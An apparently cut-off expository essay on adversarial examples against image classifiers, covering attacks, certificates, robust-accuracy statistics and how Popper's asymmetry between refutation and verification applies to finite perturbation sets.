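# Single counterexamples against universally quantified robustness claims

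## Adversarial examples, attacks and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly, although the correct answer has not changed. A model is robust at an input if no alteration of an agreed kind has this effect. Because this claim covers every permitted version of the input, one adversarial example refutes it, but repeated failures to find one do not prove it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper emphasized a similar asymmetry between refuting and verifying general statements. Machine-learning research accordingly distinguishes attacks, which search for adversarial examples, from certificates, which prove that no permitted alteration produces one.

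NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind back to 1988 and dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a handful of ordinary photographs so slightly that the change was hard to see, and got an image-recognition network to label every one of them "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the picture most people in the field know in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reprints the picture.

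### Classifiers and ReLU networks

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. When the input is a digital image, the function receives only numbers, with one brightness value per pixel if the image is grey and three if it is in colour.

Ballot scanning in American elections is a small, concrete case. Voters fill in ovals ("bubbles") on a paper ballot, and a scanner decides which ones are filled. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers with common designs to make that decision, but did not test any machine in use. Each classifier receives a bubble as a grey image of 40 by 50 pixels, or 2,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 255 (white), which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. It then labels the bubble "marked" or "empty".

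The simplest of their classifiers is linear. It multiplies each of the 2,000 pixel values by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks the label according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. Training adjusts the 2,000 weights and the constant until the classifier gives the right answers on a large set of labelled bubbles.

A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. Between layers, each sum passes through a simple function, very often the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define a ReLU network as a combination of only sums, multiplications by constants and ReLUs. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network assigns the label with the highest score. With two labels,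 a single score and a threshold are enough.

A toy version of the network takes two pixels with darkness *a* and *b*. It computes h = max(0, a + b − 0.5) and outputs "marked" if 10h is greater than 0.5, and "empty" otherwise. For a = b = 0.2, a + b − 0.5 is −0.1, so h is 0 and the output is "empty". Real networks do the same sort of arithmetic on a much larger scale. One of the ballot classifiers, a widely used design called ResNet-20, has 568,033 adjustable numbers, none of them chosen by hand.

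### The perturbation set

A robustness claim needs a limit on the changes it covers, since anyone free to repaint the whole image can turn an empty bubble into a filled one. The usual limit is a number ε (epsilon), the most by which any single pixel value may move. The perturbation set of an image x then contains every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

with all values still between 0 and 1. All 2,000 pixels may move at once, each in its own direction. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels. On the ballot images Mahmood and colleagues judged changes of that size imperceptible on screen, and began to notice them at 16/255.

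This neighbourhood is small but contains a great many images. If the altered image must be an ordinary file with 256 grey levels, each pixel has between 9 and 17 permitted values (9 for a pure white pixel, which can only get darker). The perturbation set of one bubble therefore contains at least 9²⁰⁰⁰ images, a number with 1,909 digits.

The *pointwise claim* of robustness at an image is that the model answers correctly on every member of that image's perturbation set. An adversarial example is any member that the model gets wrong. For an empty bubble, this would be an image that still looks empty, with every pixel within eight grey levels of the original, but that the classifier labels "marked". If the model misreads the original, the claim is false, because the original belongs to its own perturbation set. Marro and Lombardi instead define an adversarial example as a member x′ on which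 the model's answer differs from its answer on the original, x. The two definitions agree when the model reads the original correctly and the true label is the same across the set.

That last condition is an assumption that holds only while ε is small. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier could then do better than guess.

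Two more assumptions simplify the logic. First, both sides have agreed on the perturbation set beforehand. Carlini and colleagues insist on this because, without a precise statement of what the attacker may do, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. An attacker who goes outside the agreed set may learn something useful about the model but has not refuted the claim. Second, the model is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. Some defences add fresh random numbers each time the model runs, so whether they get an image wrong is a matter of probability. Under these two assumptions, a proposed image is a counterexample if and only if every pixel lies within ε of its original value and the model's answer is wrong.

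### Searching for a counterexample

For a linear classifier, the most damaging change can be calculated without a search. Each pixel adds its weight times its value to the total, so the worst change moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, this shifts the total by εmn. Suppose the ballot classifier's 2,000 weights had an average magnitude of 0.1 (an invented figure). At ε = 8/255, the total would shift by 0.0314 × 0.1 × 2,000, or about 6.3, though no pixel had visibly changed. If the empty bubble's total were 5 below the threshold for "marked", this altered image would be an adversarial example. (The calculation ignores the fact that a white pixel cannot get any whiter, which makes the true shift somewhat smaller.) Images are so vulnerable because n is large, and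 thousands of tiny changes all shift the total in the same direction.

Random changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. In their experiment on handwritten digits, 51% were still classified correctly after random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none were after calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large.

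The linear shortcut fails in a ReLU network because changing the image can switch units on or off, which alters the effect of any further change. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within ε of a given image is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be easier, but it helps explain why most attacks used in practice are what Marro and Lombardi call heuristic, meaning that they may fail even when an adversarial example exists.

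Most attacks use the gradient, which lists how fast the *loss*, a measure of the model's error, would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate it. The panda attack took one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raised the loss. The standard method since *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. PGD may stop where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest possible, so attackers often restart it from random points in the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the searches on any one image ended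 at very similar losses. This is encouraging, but they conceded that a much higher loss could exist at an isolated point the searches had not reached.

A flat region is worse for a gradient search than a local maximum. In the toy network above, with ε = 0.1, the perturbation set of a = b = 0.2 includes the image a = b = 0.3. This image is an adversarial example because h is 0.1, 10h is 1, and the answer is "marked". But at the starting point h is 0, and it stays 0 if either pixel darkens a little. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the search has no direction to follow. A random restart has a one in eight chance of landing where the slope is not zero, and with 2,000 pixels the chance can be far smaller. Flat regions are also easy to create deliberately. *MoCo-EA* (2026) describes a test in which an extra step rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before the network receives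 it. The output then changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and attacks that rely on it stop working, even if the network is no harder to fool.

This happened by accident on the ballots. Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 bubbles that a ResNet-20 had read correctly and ran a refined version of PGD at ε = 8/255. With the usual loss, the attack failed on 30.4% of them because of rounding. For one image they examined, the network's raw scores were about 49 for "marked" and −49 for "empty", and the software rounded the resulting confidences to exactly 1 and 0. The loss and its slope were then both zero. The researchers switched to a loss based on the difference between the raw scores, which does not go flat in this way, and the attack succeeded on all 1,000.

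A second ResNet-20 was trained only on clear-cut bubbles. With the usual loss, the attack did not change any of its answers, even at ε = 255/255. At that setting the perturbation set contains every possible image, including both filled and empty bubbles, so it certainly contained images that would change the model's answer.

Gradients can also mislead an attack when they exist. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-reward method that left the network's gradients weak and erratic. PGD reduced its accuracy to 55.77%. Altered images made on an ordinarily trained network reduced it to 8.29%, so PGD had missed many adversarial examples. The limit on alterations applied to the total change in an image,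 not to each pixel.

### Proving that there is none

A certificate is a proof that a perturbation set contains no adversarial example, or a bound from which this follows. The linear classifier is again the simplest case. If no permitted change can raise the total by more than 6.3, and the empty bubble's total is 7 below the threshold, then every image in the set gets the label "empty". This proves the result for all 9²⁰⁰⁰ or more images without checking any of them individually. For ReLU networks, programs can compute similar bounds by tracking the range of values each unit can take, though tight bounds are much harder to obtain.

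A certificate holds only for the image and the ε used to calculate it. Carlini and colleagues consider this a key limitation of the approach, because a proof about one set of test images does not extend to images the model is given later.

A single image is enough to refute the pointwise claim, but proving it requires showing that no image in the set is a counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by comparing its pixels with the original and running the model once, whether the image came from a clever algorithm or a lucky guess. Checking every image in the set one at a time is possible in principle, but a computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10²⁷ of them, out of more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰.

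The ballot study contains both situations. For ResNet-20, the improved attack produced a counterexample for each of the 1,000 bubbles. For VGG-16, another network trained on the same images, the same attack at the same ε of 8/255 produced none. VGG-16 may be robust on all 1,000 of its bubbles, but proving this would require an argument that also covers the images the attack never tried.

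## What a robust-accuracy figure asserts

Researchers usually report robustness as a percentage over a test set, for example 62% robust accuracy on 10,000 images. That percentage summarizes 10,000 pointwise claims, one for each image. An adversarial example for an image counted as robust refutes the claim about that image but lowers the percentage by only 0.01 percentage points.

### From one image to a percentage

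Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label and B(x) for its perturbation set. The pointwise claim is

∀x′ ∈ B(x): f(x′) = y,

where ∀ stands for "for every" and ∈ for "in". Its negation begins with ∃, "there is":

∃x′ ∈ B(x): f(x′) ≠ y.

Any x′ that makes the negation true is an adversarial example. Exactly one of the two statements is true of each image, even if no one knows which.

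Now let R(x, y) be 1 if the pointwise claim is true and 0 if it is false. For n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ,

robust accuracy = [R(x₁, y₁) + R(x₂, y₂) + … + R(xₙ, yₙ)] / n.

Carlini and colleagues give a more general formula, which takes the worst loss an attacker can cause within each input's perturbation set and averages it over the inputs. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the worst loss for an image is 1 − R, and the average is 1 minus the robust accuracy.

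Each R depends on a universal statement, and their average is the fraction of those statements that are true. Robust accuracy of 62% on 10,000 images means that 6,200 pointwise claims are true and 3,800 are false, but it doesn't show which. Two models could both reach 62% and have as few as 2,400 robust images in common.

The claim "at least 62%" has a more complicated form than a pointwise claim. It means that for some group of 6,200 images, the model answers correctly on every member of each image's perturbation set. Refuting it takes adversarial examples for 3,801 different images, and multiple examples for the same image count only once.

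### What one counterexample does

Suppose the figure is exactly 62.00%, and someone then finds an adversarial example for one of the 6,200 images counted as robust. The pointwise claim for that image is false, regardless of the results on other images. The figure drops to 61.99%, so "exactly 62.00%" was also false, but a table that rounds to one decimal place would still show 62.0%. An adversarial example for one of the 3,800 images already counted as failures would not change the figure.

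Other averages are just as insensitive to a single counterexample. Carlini and colleagues mention a common alternative to robust accuracy, the average or median size of the smallest change to each image that fools the model. Finding a smaller change for one image lowers the average slightly and may leave the median unchanged.

The exception is a figure of 100%, which requires all n terms to equal 1. The claim is then universal again, because it is true only if the model answers correctly on every member of every perturbation set. A single adversarial example for any of the images refutes it.

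### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest around a claim of this kind. Defenders would submit a program that receives an image and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have the program's full code and weights. One unambiguous picture of a bird that the program labelled "bicycle", or the reverse, would break the defence, however well it did on everything else. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) described the goal as "zero confident classification errors".

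The contest had no perturbation set, so attackers could take new photographs, render images on a computer or combine existing ones. The claim therefore covered every unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle, a far larger class than researchers usually test. Brown and colleagues estimated that the images within 16 grey levels of some test image in ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, make up an extremely small fraction of all possible images of that size.

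Dropping the perturbation set makes a counterexample harder to check. A new picture has no label, so the organizers planned to show each one to at least three people. It would count only if all of them were certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and it had to fill at least half the picture. Defenders could appeal the verdict.

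A program that always abstains never makes an error, so it would satisfy the claim. To prevent this, the rules required each defence to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. It could abstain without limit on anything else.

The first defence to survive 90 days after the organizers put a prize on it would win half the prize money, though survival would not prove the defence free of errors.

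Entrants first faced a warm-up against three fixed attack methods. Brown and colleagues expected some entrants to beat it with tricks, and published one such trick themselves. Their program added random noise to each image and reduced its output to ones and zeros. This stopped two of the three attacks but did not solve the underlying problem.

The project's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, dated 14 December 2019, that scored 100% on every warm-up test, under scoring that lets a program abstain on a fifth of the images. According to the page, the organizers were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue, a directory of open-source software, lists the last change to the code as 17 September 2020 on its own page titled *unrestricted adversarial examples*. There is no sign that the full contest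 ever opened.

### The test set and the population

Robust accuracy as defined above concerns n particular images, but people who use a classifier mostly care about the images it will receive later. For them the relevant quantity is p, the probability that the pointwise claim is true of a new image from the same source. The test-set figure, r, only estimates p, and would do so even if we knew all 10,000 truth values.

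Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far apart r and p are likely to be. If the test images are independent draws from the source, and nobody used them to build or select the model, then for any margin t

P(|r − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t. With n = 10,000,

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136.

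The margin is therefore about ±1.4 percentage points, so a test-set figure of 62% is compatible with a population figure between 60.6% and 63.4%. With 1,000 images the margin grows to ±4.3 points. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat cautious because it holds for every value of p. The usual normal approximation gives about ±1 point for a figure of 62% on 10,000 images. By either estimate, the 0.01 points that one counterexample can remove are much smaller than the sampling uncertainty.

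Even a perfect score doesn't show that every image from the source is robust. Suppose someone has proved the pointwise claim for all 10,000 test images. By the same arithmetic, if 3 in every 10,000 images from the source were not robust, a sample of this size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Finding one such image would refute the claim about every image, though p might still be 99.97%.

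Hoeffding's margin accounts only for sampling error. If r comes from attacks that may have missed adversarial examples, the margin applies to the share of images on which those attacks fail, and p may be much lower than that share.

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test that shows this limit. The test uses a sample of independent images to decide whether a named attack succeeds on less than a chosen share of the image population. It also caps the probability of declaring a model safe when the true share is above that threshold. The guarantee holds for every setting of the attack that the researchers include, such as its number of steps, but does not extend to other attacks.

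### Robustness to most changes

Some researchers weaken the claim about each image instead. *Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that the model answers correctly when the change to the input is random:

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y),

where δ is a change drawn from a stated distribution. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, credit the concept to a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues.

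The toy network from the previous section shows the difference. It outputs "marked" when a + b is greater than 0.55, so for the empty bubble a = b = 0.2 with ε = 0.1, the image a = b = 0.3 refutes the pointwise claim. But if both pixels take random values between 0.1 and 0.3, with every value equally likely, their sum exceeds 0.55 only 1 time in 32, so probabilistic robustness is 31/32, or about 96.9%.

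A claim of "at least 95%" for this image can be true even though the adversarial example exists. To refute it, a critic needs adversarial examples that together account for more than 5% of the probability. The perturbation sets of the ballot images are too large for anyone to reach that share by listing cases. Random sampling can make such a claim very implausible, though Popper held that no finite run of observations strictly contradicts a statement of probability.

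If the pointwise claim is true, probabilistic robustness is 100% for every distribution that stays within the perturbation set. The reverse inference is much weaker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who ran a million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so they could hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but an attacker who deliberately searches for the failure may well find it.

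The distribution is part of the claim, much as ε is part of a pointwise claim. In the toy example, a distribution that favoured values near 0.2 would give a higher figure for the same network and image. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir draw their changes from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. This makes small changes the most likely but sets no sharp limit like ε, so their figure also covers changes that a pointwise claim would exclude.

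Researchers accept the weaker claim largely for practical reasons. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a compromise between training for average accuracy, which leaves models fragile, and training against the worst case, which tends to make them less accurate on ordinary inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, add that many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable level.

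Their experiments suggest that training for worst-case robustness, the stronger aim, often improves probabilistic robustness as well. They compared 229 trained models on seven image datasets. In most cases, training on adversarial examples improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness did. The specialized methods were more accurate on unaltered images but somewhat less resistant to attack.

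### One change shared by all inputs

Under a pointwise claim, an attacker can design a separate change for each image, though in practice there may be no time to do so. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) considers an attacker who must choose one change in advance and apply it to every input. Researchers call such a change a *universal adversarial perturbation* if it fools the model on most inputs.

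The word "universal" is a little misleading here, because what matters is the order of the quantifiers. Compare two statements about a set of images:

- For every image, there is a permitted change that fools the model.
- There is a permitted change that fools the model on every image.

If one change works on every image, then every image has a change that works, so the lower statement implies the upper one, but not the other way around.

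For example, an attacker can shift the linear ballot classifier's total by up to 6.3 if we ignore, as before, that pixels cannot go beyond black or white. Suppose 50 empty bubbles have totals 5 below the threshold and 50 marked bubbles have totals 5 above it. With a separate change for each bubble, the attacker can push every total across the threshold, so robust accuracy is 0%. A shared change moves all 100 totals by the same amount in the same direction. If it pushes the empty bubbles' totals above the threshold, it also pushes the marked bubbles' totals further above it. A shared change can therefore cause errors on at most half the bubbles, so accuracy under the worst shared change is 50%.

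Robust accuracy is the average accuracy when each image receives the change that is worst for it. Accuracy under the worst shared change is the average when all images receive the same change, chosen to make that average as low as possible. It can never be lower than robust accuracy, because an attacker who can choose a separate change for each image could also choose the same one for all of them.

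One counterexample can still refute a claim about shared changes, but it must be a change that fools the model on enough images. For example, a single change that fools the model on 11% of a test set refutes the claim that no permitted change fools it on more than 10%. An adversarial example for one image does not refute this claim, so checking a proposed counterexample requires running the model on many images.

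Xu and Singh found that training for this weaker goal reduces accuracy less. They trained networks to have provable limits on the damage from shared changes. On unaltered images, these networks were up to 10.3% more accurate than networks trained with the usual methods for proving robustness to separate changes.

### Unchanged and correct predictions

Marro and Lombardi require only an unchanged answer, f(x′) = f(x), not a correct one. A classifier that labels every bubble "empty" meets their condition, since no change to the image affects its answer, but its robust accuracy is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of empty and marked bubbles.

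A model is correct throughout a perturbation set if and only if it is correct on the original and its answer never changes. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample to the claim that the answer never changes without knowing the correct label, which is useful once a model is in operation and receives unlabelled images.

Authors do not always distinguish between the versions. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original input correctly for an altered copy to count as an adversarial example. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues define probabilistic robustness with a formula that uses the correct label, but describe it in words as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. Xu and Singh use the correct label to define an adversarial change to one image, and the model's original prediction to define a universal one.

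The choice affects the published number. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images, a model reads 9,400 correctly. Its answer is constant across the perturbation set for 6,500 images, and for 6,200 of these the answer is also correct. Several percentages then describe the same model:

| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 6,500 / 10,000 | 65% |
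| Answer always correct (robust accuracy) | 6,200 / 10,000 | 62% |
| Answer always correct, among images read correctly at first | 6,200 / 9,400 | 66% |
| Images read correctly at first that an attacker can spoil | 3,200 / 10,000 | 32% |

Feng and colleagues use a measure like the one in the last row, restricted to what a particular attack can achieve. Subtracting it from 100% gives 68%, which is six points higher than the robust accuracy of 62% because it includes the 600 images that the model misclassified before anyone altered them.

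## Popper's asymmetry and claims about finite sets

Around 1930, Moritz Schlick and other philosophers in Vienna held that a genuine statement must be conclusively verifiable. Popper (1959) replied in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that no law of nature could pass this test. A law covers an unlimited number of cases, but observers record only a finite number. Popper proposed instead that a theory belongs to empirical science if observations could refute it.

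The proposal relies on a difference between two kinds of inference. A singular statement describes one particular thing, as in "this raven is white", while a universal statement covers everything of a kind, as in "all ravens are black". No list of singular statements entails a universal law, but one singular statement can contradict it. The refutation follows a rule that logicians call modus tollens:

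- If all ravens are black, then this raven is black.
- This raven is not black.
- Therefore, not all ravens are black.

An adversarial example refutes a pointwise claim by the same rule: a classifier that was robust at an empty bubble would label every permitted copy "empty", and it labels this one "marked". (In physics, a prediction usually depends on further assumptions as well, so a failed prediction may be the fault of one of those.)

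### Does refutation just verify the opposite?

Anyone who refutes "all swans are white" also verifies "there is a swan that is not white". Critics of Popper concluded from this that verification and falsification are the same act, and that the asymmetry between them is only verbal. Their premise is true of adversarial attacks, since an adversarial example refutes the pointwise claim and verifies its negation.

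Popper had already conceded much of this in the 1934 book. The negation of a universal statement is an existential one, which begins "there is", so an observation that refutes one verifies the other. A single observation can therefore verify an existential statement, but none can refute one that covers all of space and time. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Popper therefore wrote that "no asymmetry of any purely logical relationship is involved".

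The asymmetry comes from the choice of evidence. Scientists test their statements against singular reports, such as a reading on an instrument or the colour of one bird. Such reports can refute a law but not verify it, and the reverse is true of existential statements.

Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, returned to the objection, accepting all its premises but rejecting its conclusion. A finite set of true singular reports may refute a law but can never establish one, even if the refutation is described as a verification of the law's negation. Popper compared this to arithmetic, where negative numbers mirror positive ones in many ways, yet only positive numbers have real square roots.

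Popper added that universal statements are logically stronger. If all things have property P, then this particular thing has P, and if this thing has P, then something has P. Neither inference works in reverse. This is why a universal statement can explain and predict particular events, while an existential statement on its own is usually too weak to explain anything.

The reply succeeds as long as all the evidence consists of singular reports. An attack produces evidence of this kind, because each run of the model gives its answer on one image. A certificate provides a different kind of evidence, which can refute the existential statement that the perturbation set contains an adversarial example.

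### The argument for carrying the asymmetry over

If Popper's reasoning explained why attacks cannot prove robustness, the argument would go like this:

1. Finitely many singular statements can refute a universal statement but cannot verify it.
2. The pointwise claim of robustness is a universal statement.
3. Each run of the model on an image establishes one singular statement.
4. Therefore, runs of the model can refute a pointwise claim but cannot verify it.

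The conclusion fairly describes what researchers experience when they attack a model. But "universal" has two senses in the argument, which Popper carefully distinguished.

Popper distinguished *strictly universal* statements from *numerically universal* ones. His example of the first was the law that the energy of a harmonic oscillator, an idealized vibrating system, never falls below a certain amount. This covers every oscillator at any place and time. His example of the second was that no human being now living on the earth is taller than a certain height, say eight feet. Logicians write both statements with "for every", but the people now alive form a finite class, and given enough time someone could measure them all. Popper described the numerically universal statement as "really a kind of singular statement". It is equivalent to a long conjunction: this person is no taller than eight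 feet, and neither is that one, and so on.

Popper accepted that inferences from singular statements to numerically universal ones "may be perfectly admissible". The premise that singular statements cannot verify a universal one therefore holds only for strictly universal statements. The pointwise claim is universal in the logician's sense, but the argument needs it to be strictly universal.

A robustness claim about ordinary digital images is numerically universal rather than strictly universal, because the perturbation set contains finitely many images and is defined by reference to one particular original. Popper would have treated such a class as he treated "the inhabitants of Paris", which no one can define without naming a particular place. One exception still refutes the claim by modus tollens, just as it would refute a law. But the other half of the argument, that no list of runs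 could verify the claim, fails for a finite set.

The toy network with two pixels gives an example of such a verification. It outputs "marked" if the darkness values a and b add up to more than 0.55. In the empty bubble, a = b = 0.2, which is level 51 on a scale from 0 to 255. If each pixel can move by up to eight levels, it has 17 possible values, so the perturbation set contains 17 × 17 = 289 images. In the darkest image, both pixels are at level 59, and their darkness values add up to about 0.46. Running the network on all 289 images would therefore give "empty" every time, and those singular results would verify the pointwise claim.

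If the pixels may change by up to 25 levels, the set grows to 2,601 images. The same program would find that the network labels 78 of them "marked", so the claim is false.

A list of results verifies the claim only if it covers the whole set. A census of human heights would need empirical evidence that nobody had been missed. For images, arithmetic is enough to show that the list is complete, because the original image and ε determine the permitted values of each pixel.

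### Enumerating 10³⁷⁸⁰ images

Researchers often test robustness on colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10. Each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255 each value has at most 17 settings, as in the ballot images, so the perturbation set contains up to

17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

images. Even if every value in the original were completely black or white, leaving only nine settings each, the set would contain about 10²⁹³¹.

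Popper's reasoning doesn't support treating the set as infinite merely because no computer will ever work through such a list. In answering critics of the asymmetry, Popper denied having relied on how difficult a statement is to verify. He counted an isolated existential statement as untestable because refuting it is logically impossible, and he dismissed mere practical obstacles as irrelevant. By this standard, a claim about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images has the same logical status as a claim about 289. The asymmetry concerns which statements logically follow from others, so it is unaffected by the computing time that keeps anyone from verifying pointwise claims case by case.

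The size of the set also matters less than it seems to, because a claim about a finite set can sometimes be verified without checking every case. The 289 runs in the toy example were unnecessary because the darkest permitted image falls short of the threshold and every other image in the set is lighter. The linear ballot classifier allowed a similar shortcut with 2,000 pixels.

Finiteness also makes the existential statement refutable. Popper held that nobody can refute "There is a white raven", because no boundary limits the search. "There is an adversarial example in this perturbation set" concerns a precisely bounded set, so a complete search or a proof can refute it. Both the pointwise claim and its negation are therefore decidable in principle, whereas Popper described strictly universal and strictly existential statements as decidable in only one direction.

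### Pixels as real numbers

Someone might object that the count depends on an arbitrary choice of file format. Mathematicians usually treat pixel values as real numbers, so a value can be 0.2, 0.2001 or anything in between. The perturbation set is then infinite even for a single pixel, and no finite list of runs can cover it.

A proof can still cover it, because a ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces. Each ReLU unit is either off (its output is zero) or on, so a network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns of on and off. Within one pattern, every score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and an image produces the pattern exactly when it satisfies a list of linear inequalities. To decide the pointwise claim, a program can check, for each pattern, whether some permitted image produces it and gives a wrong label the highest score. Standard linear programming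 methods can do each check exactly if the weights are fractions.

The toy network has one ReLU unit and so only two patterns. When the unit is off, the score is 0 and the answer is "empty". The unit switches on only if a + b exceeds 0.5. With ε = 8/255, the sum never exceeds about 0.46, so the unit stays off throughout the set and the claim is true of infinitely many images. With ε = 0.1, the unit can switch on, and the adversarial example a = b = 0.3 makes the claim false.

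Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, reaches the same result through a more general theory. Bollig states properties of networks in linear real arithmetic, a formal language of sums and comparisons in which "for every" and "there is" can range over all real numbers. To decide these statements, Bollig represents real numbers as infinite sequences of symbols and uses Büchi automata, machines with finitely many states that read such sequences. A question about infinitely many numbers becomes the question of whether an automaton accepts any sequence, which an algorithm can answer.

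Marro and Lombardi proved that finding adversarial examples in ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is therefore decidable, because exhaustive search can solve every problem in NP. The search always ends with the right answer, though it may take too long to be practical.

Verification is less straightforward for networks that replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which contains an exponential. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying such networks is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable, which was then an open problem. *Verisig* (2018) had shown that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights.

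Even an unfavourable answer would not reproduce Popper's asymmetry for pointwise claims. An image's margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label. If the lowest margin in the perturbation set is below zero, a search over finer and finer grids will eventually find an adversarial example, because the network is continuous and also misclassifies images close to the worst one. If it is above zero, a program can eventually prove the claim by dividing the set into smaller and smaller boxes and bounding the scores in each. Both procedures might run forever only if the lowest margin is exactly zero. *Verisig* describes a related result, in which relaxing every constraint by a small fixed amount makes the problem decidable.

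None of this arises for images stored with 256 levels, because a program can run any deterministic network on every image in the set, whatever functions its layers use.

### A theorem about a function

A more serious objection is that the pointwise claim is about mathematics, not nature. Once training has ended, the classifier's weights determine its answer on every possible image, so whether the answer changes somewhere in a perturbation set is a question of arithmetic. Running the network on an altered image is a calculation, though it may feel like an experiment to someone who cannot predict the result.

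Popper applied the distinction between strict and numerical universality "to synthetic statements only", meaning statements whose truth depends on how the world is. He covered analytic statements, which are true or false by logic and definition alone, in a sentence and a footnote. The footnote gives two mathematical examples, that every natural number has a successor and that all numbers between 10 and 20 are divisible, apart from 11, 13, 17 and 19.

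The statement about divisibility closely resembles a pointwise claim about ordinary digital images. It covers five numbers, and anyone can verify it by finding a factor of each. The statement about successors covers infinitely many numbers, but mathematicians can prove such statements without checking every case. Popper's argument that laws are unverifiable depends on scientists having only observations to derive them from, and someone who knows a network's weights has much more.

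The objection is right about the function, but the pointwise claim has another component. It requires the model's answer to be correct, and arithmetic cannot determine whether a picture shows an empty bubble. The claim therefore combines two statements:

- The function returns "empty" for every image in the set.
- "Empty" is the right answer for every image in the set.

Only the statement about the function is mathematical. The statement about the right answer is the assumption that requires a small ε. Similarly, the physical machine that is supposed to compute the function may not do so correctly. A faulty chip might return "marked" where the arithmetic gives "empty", and only observation could reveal the error.

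People without access to the weights are closer to the position of Popper's scientists. They can send images to a commercial image-recognition service and record its answers, but they cannot inspect the function that produces them, so their evidence consists of reports about individual images. The claim they are testing is still about a finite set of images, and the company that runs the service may be able to prove it.

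### Training as a process of falsification

Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead apply Popper's falsificationism to the training of a network. They treat a trained network as a collection of universal statements, one for each possible input. In the ballot case, one of these statements would be that any bubble whose scan gives exactly these 2,000 pixel values is empty.

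Each of Buchholz and Raidl's statements holds the image fixed and covers every object in the world that could produce it, whereas a pointwise claim holds the correct label fixed and covers many images. Their statements are synthetic and cover an unlimited number of bubbles, past and future, so they come much closer to Popper's strict universality. A single filled-in bubble that happened to produce the same scan would refute one of them.

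Training, on their account, tests such collections against data. Each step changes the weights and so produces a new hypothesis. If the new hypothesis has a lower average loss on the training data, it falsifies the old one and takes its place. Buchholz and Raidl draw four parallels with scientific practice:

- Researchers choose the network's design in advance and keep it fixed during training, much as scientists take their instruments for granted during an experiment.
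- The training procedure rejects hypotheses that fit the data less well.
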